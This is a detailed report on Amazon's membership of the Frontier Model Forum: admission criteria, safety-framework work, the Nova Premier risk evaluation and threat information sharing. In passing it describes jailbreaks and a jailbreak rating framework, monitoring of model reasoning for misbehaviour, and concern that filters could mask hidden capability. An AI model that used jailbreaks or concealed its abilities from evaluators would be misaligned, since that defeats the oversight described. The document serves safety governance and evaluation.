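# Amazon's membership of the Frontier Model Forum, 2024 to 2026

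## How Amazon came to join, July 2023 to May 2024

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit through which several of the largest AI companies work together on the safety and security of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. The Forum's publications seldom attribute work to one company, so the evidence on how Amazon joined comes mostly from the Forum's admission rules, its first tax return, and what Amazon had published about its models by that date.

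### What kind of body the Forum is

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices for the safety and security of frontier AI (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models) and support the development of standards; to advance the science of the subject; and to help government, academia, civil society and industry share information. The Forum's main concern is serious risk to the public, including from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders also promised to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, but the Forum has since dropped that aim from its list.

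The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and trade associations, rather than a 501(c)(3) charity. Such organisations may lobby, but the Forum says it does not. Its member firms fund it through fees.

Chris Meserole has run the Forum since October 2023. He previously directed the AI and emerging technology programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The four founders and several philanthropic donors provided more than $10 million for the fund, which was for outside research. Amazon was not yet a member, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) still credits no companies other than the four founders for the fund. Meserole hired his first employee in March 2024, two months before Amazon joined.

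An operating board of representatives from the member firms oversees the executive director. Each voting member appoints one director, according to the Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, reproduced on Siviq, a website that displays non-profits' filings. The founders had also promised an advisory board with a range of outside perspectives. In September 2024 the Forum still referred to that board in the future tense on its *Our mission* page. By September 2026 the page no longer mentioned the advisory board, and the only oversight it described was by the companies that fund the Forum.

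### What counts as a frontier model

Membership depends on the definition of a frontier model. In July 2023 the founders defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this excludes every model on the market, since no existing model can exceed the best existing one.

By September 2024 the Forum had a more usable definition. For membership, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The comparison can use a range of ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in May 2024 would therefore have to beat every model widely deployed by May 2023, but could trail models released after that. The Forum says it deliberately made the definition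 broader than the state of the art to bring in more organisations able to contribute to its work. It does not specify which benchmarks count or what qualifies as wide deployment, which leaves much to its own judgement.

### The criteria for membership

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* contains the fullest version of the criteria. A copy survives from 8 September 2024, and the text was the same in June 2025.

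The first criterion is capability. A company must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources "to develop or deploy at scale frontier AI models". The wording in the founders' 2023 version was "develop and deploy". The change is important for Amazon because it opens the Forum to a company that sells access to other developers' frontier models without having built one. Read literally, the criterion also requires only expertise and resources, so a company with the means to build a frontier model could qualify before it had done so.

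The second criterion is a track record of safety. The company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and mitigating those risks. It must show that it assesses the safety of frontier models throughout their life, using processes that may lead it to delay or suspend deployment. It must also show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of the effects on society. The requirement about delay is the most demanding on paper, but it requires only that a review could stop a release, and the company need not have decided in advance what result would do so.

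Finally, a member firm must commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. Neither the tax return nor the annual report gives a fee per company. The Forum took $2 million in dues in the year to June 2024, which was almost over when Amazon and Meta joined. It reported revenue of $3 million for the following year, when it had six members. Both totals are consistent with each member paying $500,000 a year. That would make the minimum commitment $1.5 million, though this figure is inferred from these totals, not published.

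The same criteria probably applied, in substance, in May 2024. The Forum reported in its tax return that it had established new criteria and an application process during the year to June 2024, and Amazon and Meta were the only companies it admitted in that year. But on the day of the announcement, the Forum's web page *Our purpose* still carried the founders' text, which described a charter and an executive board as yet to come. The exact wording in force on 20 May is therefore uncertain, as is whether the three-year minimum applied to Amazon. If it did, Amazon is committed until at least May 2027.

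### The announcement of 20 May 2024

The date comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates*. In the announcement, the Forum wrote that Amazon and Meta, like all member firms, had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying frontier AI models" and that they had a record of building safety mitigations into their development process. "Building toward" is looser than anything in the 2023 criteria, and it fits a company that does not yet have its own frontier model.

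In return, both companies committed to contribute meaningfully to the Forum's mission by helping to develop best practices and furthering the science of AI safety. The announcement does not specify a sum of money, a deadline or specific work for either company.

In the company's statement, David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and senior vice president for global public policy, said that Amazon would work with industry partners on the science, standards and best practices of AI safety and security, and would keep putting safeguards in place to protect consumers. He did not mention CBRN or cyber risks, or any circumstance in which Amazon would hold back a model.

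Some wikis list Zapolsky as a member of the Forum's operating board, apparently because of this statement, but the announcement only quotes him. The tax return, which covers the first six weeks of Amazon's membership, lists Meserole and people from the four founding companies as directors, but nobody from Amazon or Meta. The annual report of December 2025 names Nicole Foster, who leads global AI policy at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, as the company's board member. A speaker's biography from 2025, the Elevate Festival's *Nicole Foster*, confirms that she holds the seat. There is no record of when she took it or whether anyone held it before her.

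Mark Ryland, a director of AWS Security, also represents Amazon in industry groups that include the Forum, according to his National Cryptologic Foundation biography, *Mark Ryland*. The biography does not list him as a member of the Forum's board.

### What Amazon could point to

The Forum has not published Amazon's application, so any explanation of why the company qualified is inferred from what was public at the time. As evidence of its capability, Amazon had its own models, a cloud service that sold other companies' models, and a large stake in Anthropic.

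The models were the weakest of these. Amazon's best text model, Titan Text Premier, went on sale on 7 May 2024, less than two weeks before the announcement. AWS (2024) reported that it scored 70.4% on MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, against 70.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, so a model level with GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have met the Forum's definition of a frontier model on general benchmarks. Amazon's models seem no more likely to have qualified through high-risk capabilities, the alternative route, since Amazon maintained in 2023 that its Titan models added no safety risk beyond what a malicious actor could already do with internet access.

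Amazon had a much stronger case through Bedrock, the cloud service that lets its customers use models from several companies on infrastructure Amazon runs. By October 2023 the range included Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as well as Titan. In March 2024 Amazon announced access to Anthropic's Claude 3 family and reported that Claude 3 Opus, the strongest of the three models, outperformed GPT-4 in reasoning, mathematics and coding. A model that outperforms GPT-4 a year after GPT-4's release comfortably meets the Forum's definition. Offering such a model on Bedrock is deployment at scale in the ordinary sense of the word, and deployment is enough under the criteria. The Forum does not define "deploy", and one could object that a cloud provider only hosts what Anthropic has developed and tested. But Amazon already described itself as both a developer and a deployer of AI, filtered the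 inputs and outputs of its Titan models on Bedrock, and could suspend customers who broke the rules.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic does not by itself meet any of the membership criteria, because owning shares in a developer is neither developing nor deploying. Amazon had invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and added $2.75 billion in March 2024, for a minority position. (The Associated Press' *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) records that it doubled the total to $8 billion in November 2024.) The commercial agreement around the investment mattered more for the Forum's purposes. Anthropic took AWS as its primary cloud provider for critical work, including safety research and the development of future models. It also agreed to train those models on Amazon's chips and promised AWS customers access to later generations. Amazon was thus supplying part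 of the infrastructure that a founding member of the Forum used to build frontier models, and had good reason to expect that Bedrock would keep offering them.

The evidence on safety is more mixed. In July 2023 Amazon and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws) for biological, cyber and other risks, report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities. These commitments largely meet the Forum's request that members publicly acknowledge risk.

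Three months later, Amazon published a longer account of its practices, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), for the British government's summit on AI safety. It described how Amazon tested Titan during development, before release and afterwards, using outside red-teaming firms where its own staff lacked the expertise. The government had asked companies under what conditions they would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon named none, replying that the measurement of capabilities was an evolving science and listing questions that researchers had yet to settle, beginning with what a "capability" is. But it also wrote that AWS must mitigate all significant security risks before a service may launch. Amazon therefore had a process that could delay a release, at least over security flaws, and the Forum's criterion as worded may require no more than that.

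Amazon could also show support for research. It and the US National Science Foundation had jointly funded a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, which supported 70 faculty members at more than 40 institutions. The programme fits the requirement for independent studies of AI's effects on society, but it has little to do with CBRN and cyber risks, the Forum's main focus. In a single sentence of the same document, Amazon also said it intended to join cross-industry programmes for sharing intelligence on frontier safety risks, which is closer to the Forum's work.

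### Meta's absence, and what the admissions did to an argument

When the Forum began without Meta, one commenter in an online discussion welcomed its absence. The commenter argued that the Forum must require members to give up risky practices, and that Meta had been excluded because it wanted to keep them. The commenter added that being the only major American AI company outside the Forum would embarrass Meta.

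The argument was weak even in 2023, because Amazon was outside too and the founders had declared membership open to any organisation that met their criteria. Nothing in their announcement indicates that Meta had applied or been turned down. The admission of Amazon and Meta in May 2024 then removed the argument's premise. That month's announcement contains no sign that Meta had changed its practices to get in. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used his statement to reaffirm the company's long commitment to an open AI ecosystem, and the criteria of September 2024 contain no rule against releasing a model's weights for anyone to download.

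The Forum may still have standards, but the list of companies that had not joined was never good evidence of them. The looser wording on capability probably mattered more to Amazon than to Meta, which developed and released its own large models and could have argued that it qualified under "develop and deploy". There is also no public evidence that Amazon changed any practice to join.

### The Seoul commitments, a day later

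On 21 May 2024, the day after the announcement, Amazon and the Forum's other five members were among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. These commitments are also voluntary, but they are more specific than the Forum's criteria. *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes* (Besley, 2024) reported that each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for measuring the risks of its frontier models. The framework has to identify thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company will keep its models below those thresholds. If mitigation cannot keep a model below them, the company has agreed not to develop or deploy it. The signatories also agreed to assess risks across a model's whole life and to keep investing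 in their ability to evaluate safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Signing the Seoul commitments was a larger step for Amazon than joining the Forum, at least on paper. It had promised to publish conditions for stopping, seven months after declining to name one. Amazon signed the day after the Forum announced its admission, so the admission cannot have depended on the commitments, and the announcement does not mention Seoul. But Amazon now had to write a safety framework, which gave it a practical reason to take part in the Forum's work on such frameworks. When Amazon published its framework, it cited its endorsement of the Seoul commitments.

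## The workstreams and publications, from July 2024

Amazon joined while the Forum was dividing its work into standing groups. In an August 2024 progress update, the Forum announced workstreams on biological risk, cyber risk and the security of AI systems themselves, alongside general work on how developers should evaluate their models. The general work grew into a fourth workstream, on safety frameworks. A fifth, on nuclear risk, was listed in the Forum's website menu in March 2026 but not in June 2025.

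### How the Forum produces a document

The biology workstream is the best documented. The Forum set up a standing internal group of biosafety experts and began holding workshops with outside specialists from academia, industry and government. According to the Forum's annual report, bi-monthly meetings of internal and external experts helped inform three issue briefs between December 2024 and May 2025. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The cyber workstream has a similar group of people who lead evaluations and threat modelling (working out how an attacker could use a model to cause harm).

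The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs usually start with conversations with experts. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, draws on interviews and workshops with safety experts from across the member firms. Longer technical reports followed in 2025. On its page *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the Forum promises careful review before publication but does not name the reviewers.

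The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists sixteen issue briefs and five technical reports from Amazon's admission to the end of July 2026. Much of the output since October 2025 concerns cyber risk and AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own. This work includes a technical report on managing advanced cyber risks (February 2026) and briefs on security practices for agents (June 2026), on testing for CBRN and cyber risks in several languages, and on agents that use biological tools (both July 2026). A brief from January 2026 covers chain-of-thought monitorability, or how far a developer can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The only item on nuclear risk is a research update, also from January 2026.

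### Whether the Forum credits Amazon

Most of these documents do not show whether Amazon staff contributed to them. The Forum issues its briefs and technical reports under its own name. The two main briefs on safety frameworks and the reports on risk taxonomy and third-party assessment do not list contributors. The annual report names ten speakers from a panel that the Forum held in Paris in February 2025, but does not give their employers.

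The Forum describes some positions as the shared view of its member firms, and so by implication of Amazon. It is unclear from this wording whether Amazon's experts attended the workshops, wrote any of the text or raised no objection.

*Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* is the Frontier Model Forum publication that most clearly credits Amazon. The Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December 2026. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The framework rates cyber jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how broad that capability is, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. Developers can then fix the most dangerous ones first. In the announcement, Hart Rossman, vice president of security at AWS, said that Amazon "was glad to contribute to the framework's development",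 but he did not specify the contribution. Executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI also provided statements.

### What the Forum advises on safety frameworks

The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, sets out what the Forum called a preliminary consensus among member firms on five components of a safety framework. A framework should identify severe risks, set thresholds, explain how the developer will test for them, describe the safeguards that apply when a model reaches one, and assign responsibility within the company. The Forum linked each component to one or more of the Seoul commitments.

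Three months later, *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* compared ways of setting a threshold. Developers can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but it is a poor guide to danger, because a small model may have harmful abilities and a large one may not. The most direct approach would be to estimate the probability and scale of harm, as in aviation, but AI has no comparable record of failures. The Forum therefore considered capability thresholds an effective compromise. These specify the abilities that would make a model's risk unacceptable without safeguards. The Forum also saw promise in thresholds based on outcomes, which Meta had just adopted.

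The four technical reports of 2025 concern implementation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from April, describes three methods of testing. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model with one it has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe would-be attackers lack and would need in order to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, some people attempt a safe imitation of a long sequence of attack steps with the model, others attempt it without, and the developer measures the difference. Threat simulations are demanding, but they rely less on assumptions about which skills matter. The Forum advises developers using any of these methods to check that a low score reflects inability and not a refusal to answer.

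The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) distinguishes two decisions. A developer first asks whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether safeguards reduce the risk enough for release or further training. The Forum also discusses what to measure the risk against. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, is consistent but may hold back a careful developer while others proceed. Measuring only what a model adds to existing tools avoids that problem but permits "risk creep", in which small increases add up to a large one.

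The Forum's report on mitigations, also from June, covers five kinds of safeguard. Developers can limit what a model knows, train it to refuse, detect and block misuse, restrict access, and help others defend themselves. The Forum acknowledges that filtering dangerous material out of the training data can also remove useful science, and that a few dozen harmful examples may be enough to undo safety training.

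The Forum's August report on third-party assessments describes three possible functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's own results, test the model with methods they choose, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, but a model close to one may also benefit from independent testing.

### Amazon's framework, component by component

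Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. The table compares it with the five components in the November 2024 brief.

| Component | What the Forum asks for | What Amazon's framework contains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | CBRN and cyber risks, with expert advice and threat models | CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research; a promise to work with experts on threat models, but no worked-out models |
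| Thresholds | Clear thresholds and the reasons for them | One threshold per risk, with little explanation of why it sits where it does |
| Assessment | Methods and timing of tests, and publication where appropriate | Benchmarks, red-teaming and studies with human users; tests during training, before release and before major updates; publication of information at launch |
| Mitigation | Safeguards for each threshold, and a commitment to pause development or public deployment if they fall short | A general list of safeguards and a commitment not to deploy; no commitment to pause development |
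| Governance | Internal compliance, oversight, updates and transparency | Reports to senior leadership, which decides on release; a review at least once a year; no standing outside oversight |

Amazon's framework addresses all five components and goes beyond them by including automated AI research as a risk. In November 2024, the Forum had found no broad consensus on risks other than CBRN and cyber. The framework is also a clear advance on 2023, when Amazon named no condition for stopping.

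Amazon's thresholds are high. A model reaches the CBRN threshold only if it gives a non-expert enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. To reach the cyber threshold, it must enable a moderately skilled attacker to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. To reach the AI research threshold, it must replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risk. Each risk has only one threshold, so a model that comes close without reaching it triggers no additional safeguards under the framework.

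The commitment on mitigation is also limited to public deployment. Amazon promises not to deploy a model publicly if its safeguards are inadequate, but its framework has no equivalent rule for development or for use inside the company. This satisfies the brief's summary table, where the Forum asks for a pause in either development or public deployment. In the body of the brief, however, the Forum describes restrictions on both, and at Seoul the companies had agreed not to develop or deploy such a model. The gap matters most for automated AI research, because a model that could do it would pose a risk within Amazon before any customer had access to the model.

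Amazon also measures CBRN and cyber risk by "uplift", the help a model gives beyond publicly available research and existing tools. Amazon lists internet search as one such tool but doesn't say whether other companies' models count. If they do, a model less capable than the best on the market could hardly ever cross either threshold, however dangerous its abilities. According to the Forum's June report, Microsoft includes open-weight models (those anyone can download) in its comparison, and Meta includes other frontier models.

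### How much of this came from the Forum

The match with the brief is weak evidence that the Forum influenced Amazon. The Forum drew its five components from the Seoul commitments and from frameworks already published, and it cited those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Magic, a developer outside the Forum. Amazon could have used the same material without belonging to the Forum.

Companies outside the Forum wrote similar documents. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of twelve companies, only six of them Forum members. METR had already found in August 2024, before the Forum published either of its briefs on frameworks, that every policy it studied used capability thresholds. METR also gave Amazon feedback on its framework, so these ideas could have reached the company through METR as well. The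 Forum's brief on thresholds came out in the same month as Amazon's framework, so it could have shaped the framework only through earlier drafts or discussions among members. Neither Amazon nor the Forum has described any such drafts or discussions.

Amazon's framework twice cites the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024. It cites the taxonomy once when explaining uplift studies, which are controlled trials of people working with and without a model, and again for the term "safeguards evaluation", which means a test of whether protective measures work. Amazon therefore took at least some of its testing vocabulary from the Forum, but the framework cites no Forum document for its thresholds.

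Amazon also names the Forum twice in the framework, once as a channel for sharing information about threats and once among the bodies where it can share findings and adopt other companies' recommendations. It repeated the second point almost word for word in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, a voluntary disclosure from October 2025. Neither document identifies a recommendation that Amazon adopted.

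The Forum also used Amazon's work. In its June report, the Forum quotes Amazon's framework on uplift and on whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". It uses the framework, along with those of the other five members, as an example of current practice. The framework is public, so the Forum could have quoted it even if Amazon were not a member.

### The Nova Premier evaluation

In July 2025 Amazon published its first full evaluation under the framework. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, tested what was then Amazon's most capable model for all three risks and concluded that it was safe to release. The paper appeared after the Forum's report on capability assessments and a month before the one on third-party assessments.

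On multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, Nova Premier scored 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry, two and three percentage points above its predecessor, Nova Pro. Its gains were larger on laboratory procedure. It scored 48% against Nova Pro's 34% on a 108-question test of correcting errors in protocols, and 23% against 10% on a similar test with open-ended answers. Because Nova Premier beat Nova Pro on all four tests, a relative assessment of the kind the Forum describes could not clear it. Krishna and colleagues added that the knowledge scores were typical of frontier models, which generally score between 40% and 90%, though a range that wide offers little reassurance.

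Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then selected 120 prompts in synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts scored each of the model's answers blind. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats.

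That finding is compatible with release under Amazon's rules, because the model had not crossed the threshold. But it is less reassuring than the paper's introduction, where Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe. The exercise had no comparison group, so it did not measure uplift, which Amazon uses to define the threshold. It was closer to the Forum's bottleneck assessment than to a threat simulation. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory, and promise more rigorous studies for later models.

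For cyber risk, they used forty public capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system or file to find hidden text. Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but was no better at the challenges. In at least one case, however, a content filter stopped the model before it produced a working exploit. Such failures are weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, so the Forum advises developers to distinguish refusal from inability. Amazon's framework also calls for "maximal capability evaluations" to find the limits of what a model can do. Amazon's security teams separately tried to use the model to write malware that evades detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. The paper gives no figures for these attempts and mentions no outside reviewer.

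On automated AI research, METR read transcripts of six engineering tasks and rescored Nova Premier's submissions, all of which either failed to work or fell well short of the reference solutions. Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed. Other AI models, acting as judges, flagged behaviour for review in 56% of the scenarios, against 33% for Nova Pro, but Amazon found that none of it crossed a threshold. METR agreed that Nova Premier was below the threshold for AI research. However, it noted that filters had been active during the simulations and recommended repeating some tests without them to rule out hidden ability.

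Under the Forum's later classification, METR's work was mostly confirmation, because METR reviewed tests that Amazon had run. Nemesys chose its own prompts, so its work was closer to independent testing. Its biology result is also the strongest reason to think that Nova Premier needed more independent testing.

Krishna and colleagues cite nine works, none from the Forum. The Forum's April report lists some of the same benchmarks, but as ones already in common use. The paper is therefore evidence of how closely Amazon's practice matched the Forum's advice, but not of where that practice came from. In its October 2025 disclosure, Amazon still used Nova Premier as its example of an evaluation under the framework.

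### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also supports outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which its annual report describes as a $12 million initiative. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, which had run it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was winding down. A first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In November 2025 the Forum awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 more recipients for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content.

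One grantee, SecureBio, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Krishna and colleagues did not use it on Nova Premier. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. Nemesys also assessed Amazon's model, but there is no public evidence that the Forum brought Nemesys and Amazon together.

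There is no record of Amazon contributing to the fund. The Forum credits its four founders, three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn, an individual donor. Amazon's membership fees may support the fund indirectly, now that the Forum manages the grants itself, but the published accounts do not show how the Forum pays for that work.

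## Sharing information on threats, from March 2025

Sharing information about AI risks was one of the Forum's mandates from the start, and in 2023 Amazon wrote that it intended to join industry programmes of this kind. The member firms formalised the work in March 2025, ten months after Amazon joined, by signing an information-sharing agreement. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March, according to its publication *FMF Information Sharing*.

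### What the member firms signed

All six member firms, including Amazon, signed the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing itself as voluntary, so Amazon is probably free to decide what it discloses even though it has signed.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, confirmed to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026 that all the members are party to the agreement. He named Amazon as one of the six members in his written testimony. The House published that testimony in the same file as *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), the statement of a Google executive. Meserole also called the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from the terms of membership.

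The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and a firm might share what it knows about the group responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with making CBRN weapons. The Forum chose a narrow scope so that the teams working on these problems would receive the information and could act on it.

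Before the signing, the Forum tested briefings based on material that members had already published. It notified researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had described and about OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models. In its announcement, the Forum attributes no other contributions to particular companies. Amazon may have received the briefings, but the Forum does not name the recipients.

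### Why competitors need safeguards

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and safety information can be commercially sensitive. For example, if a company warns competitors that its unreleased model has dangerous hacking skills, it also reveals how capable the model is.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains why antitrust law deters companies even from sharing information when doing so is probably legal. Whether sharing is legal often depends on the facts of each case, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several companies' models may have to wait for lawyers before contacting anyone. In late 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Forum's members signed their agreement a few months later, after the Forum had spent about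 a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the firms' experts and lawyers.

Confidentiality protects the companies' intellectual property and also the public, since an attacker could use a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) adds that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will expose them to regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage.

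The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The brief lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security only, including testing models, improving safeguards, detecting misuse and preparing for incidents. Amazon could presumably use another member's jailbreak to test Nova, its own family of models, but not to make Nova a better product in general. The two purposes can be hard to separate. One permitted use is to create synthetic training data that corrects a known safety gap, and the same engineers may well work on a model's safety and its performance.

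### What the Forum reported after a year

On 16 February 2026 the Forum published a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reported that member firms had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer.

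The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology, which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, someone may ask about a software flaw in order to repair it or to exploit it. Refusing all such questions would fail defenders, but answering them all would help attackers. The resources include documents on emerging practice for how models should respond, and datasets for testing whether models respond that way. These resources are the clearest product of the agreement that the Forum has described, and they connect the sharing to the biology and cyber workstreams. In February the Forum planned to release more about them later in the year.

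The Forum also planned to try voluntary sharing with non-member companies, beginning with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and was exploring suitable ways to share with governments. Neither document names a non-member company that had joined the sharing. The Forum also wants to use the system to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish.

### Sharing, reporting and response

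In the May brief, the Forum separates information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. The table follows its distinctions.

| Activity | When it happens | Direction | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously, usually ahead of any incident | Among all participants | Companies, researchers and governments |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, within a set period | Usually from a company to an authority | The company and its regulators or oversight bodies |
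| Incident response | In real time, once a company has identified an incident | Depends on the case | The company's own teams and affected parties, with outside help where needed |

If Amazon found a jailbreak in Nova and warned OpenAI and Google, that would be information sharing. If someone had used the jailbreak to cause serious harm, Amazon might also have to notify a regulator, which would be incident reporting. Cutting off the attacker's access and fixing the safeguard would be incident response.

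The Forum's agreement covers only information sharing. Two days after the brief, the Forum stated in slides for a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. Regulators therefore do not automatically learn of Amazon's incidents through its participation, and there is no sign that participation could replace a legally required report.

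The Forum recommends that lawmakers keep information-sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting, so that a company does not trigger a duty to report just by warning its peers. This suits the member firms, which would have to do the reporting. But the reasoning is sound for near misses and early warning signs, which companies could easily keep to themselves if disclosure brought legal trouble. It is less persuasive for serious incidents, because a regulator needs that information whether or not the company wants to provide it.

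### Adversarial distillation

The best-known use of the Forum's channels is to detect adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs, at scale and against the provider's terms. On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Bloomberg did not name Amazon as one of the companies sharing this information.

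Later that month, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused actors based mainly in China of running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Ordinary distillation is a common and legitimate technique. Meserole objected to adversarial distillation because it transfers a model's advanced capabilities without its safeguards, according to the hearing transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). If the copier then releases the new model openly, anyone can misuse those capabilities. Meserole also told the subcommittee that the lead of US models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6, and that he did not think this was unrelated to distillation.

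Meserole described much more limited cooperation than Bloomberg's headline implies. He said the Forum had taken a "fairly conservative approach" under antitrust law even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had not discussed how to counter it. Both accounts can be true if the companies shared signs of distillation campaigns, then decided separately how to respond.

The agreement may explain some of this caution. A company that uses false accounts to reach a model arguably poses a threat of unauthorised access, which the agreement covers. But member firms may use shared information only for safety and security, and each also has a commercial reason to stop a rival from copying its product.

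In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) since at least late 2024. The listed targets include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, but not Amazon's Nova.

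According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through cloud providers, third-party resellers and the developers' own interfaces, and spread their activity across providers so that none would see the whole campaign. The agencies therefore recommended comparing activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers.

### Why this could matter to Amazon

The advisory's mention of cloud providers is the part most relevant to Amazon, although what it means for the company is an inference. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, and the agencies list Claude models among the targets of all six Chinese companies. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers could also run Claude in their own data centres on Amazon's equipment, and build agents with it through Bedrock. A company trying to copy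 Claude might therefore go through Amazon instead of Anthropic.

If so, Amazon could hold evidence that Anthropic lacks, such as which accounts were involved and how they behaved. It could also act on that evidence by suspending customers who break its rules. The agencies say distillers switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them, so blocking an account on Anthropic's own service would achieve little if the same customer could continue through a cloud provider. Amazon also has a financial interest in protecting Claude, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells its models.

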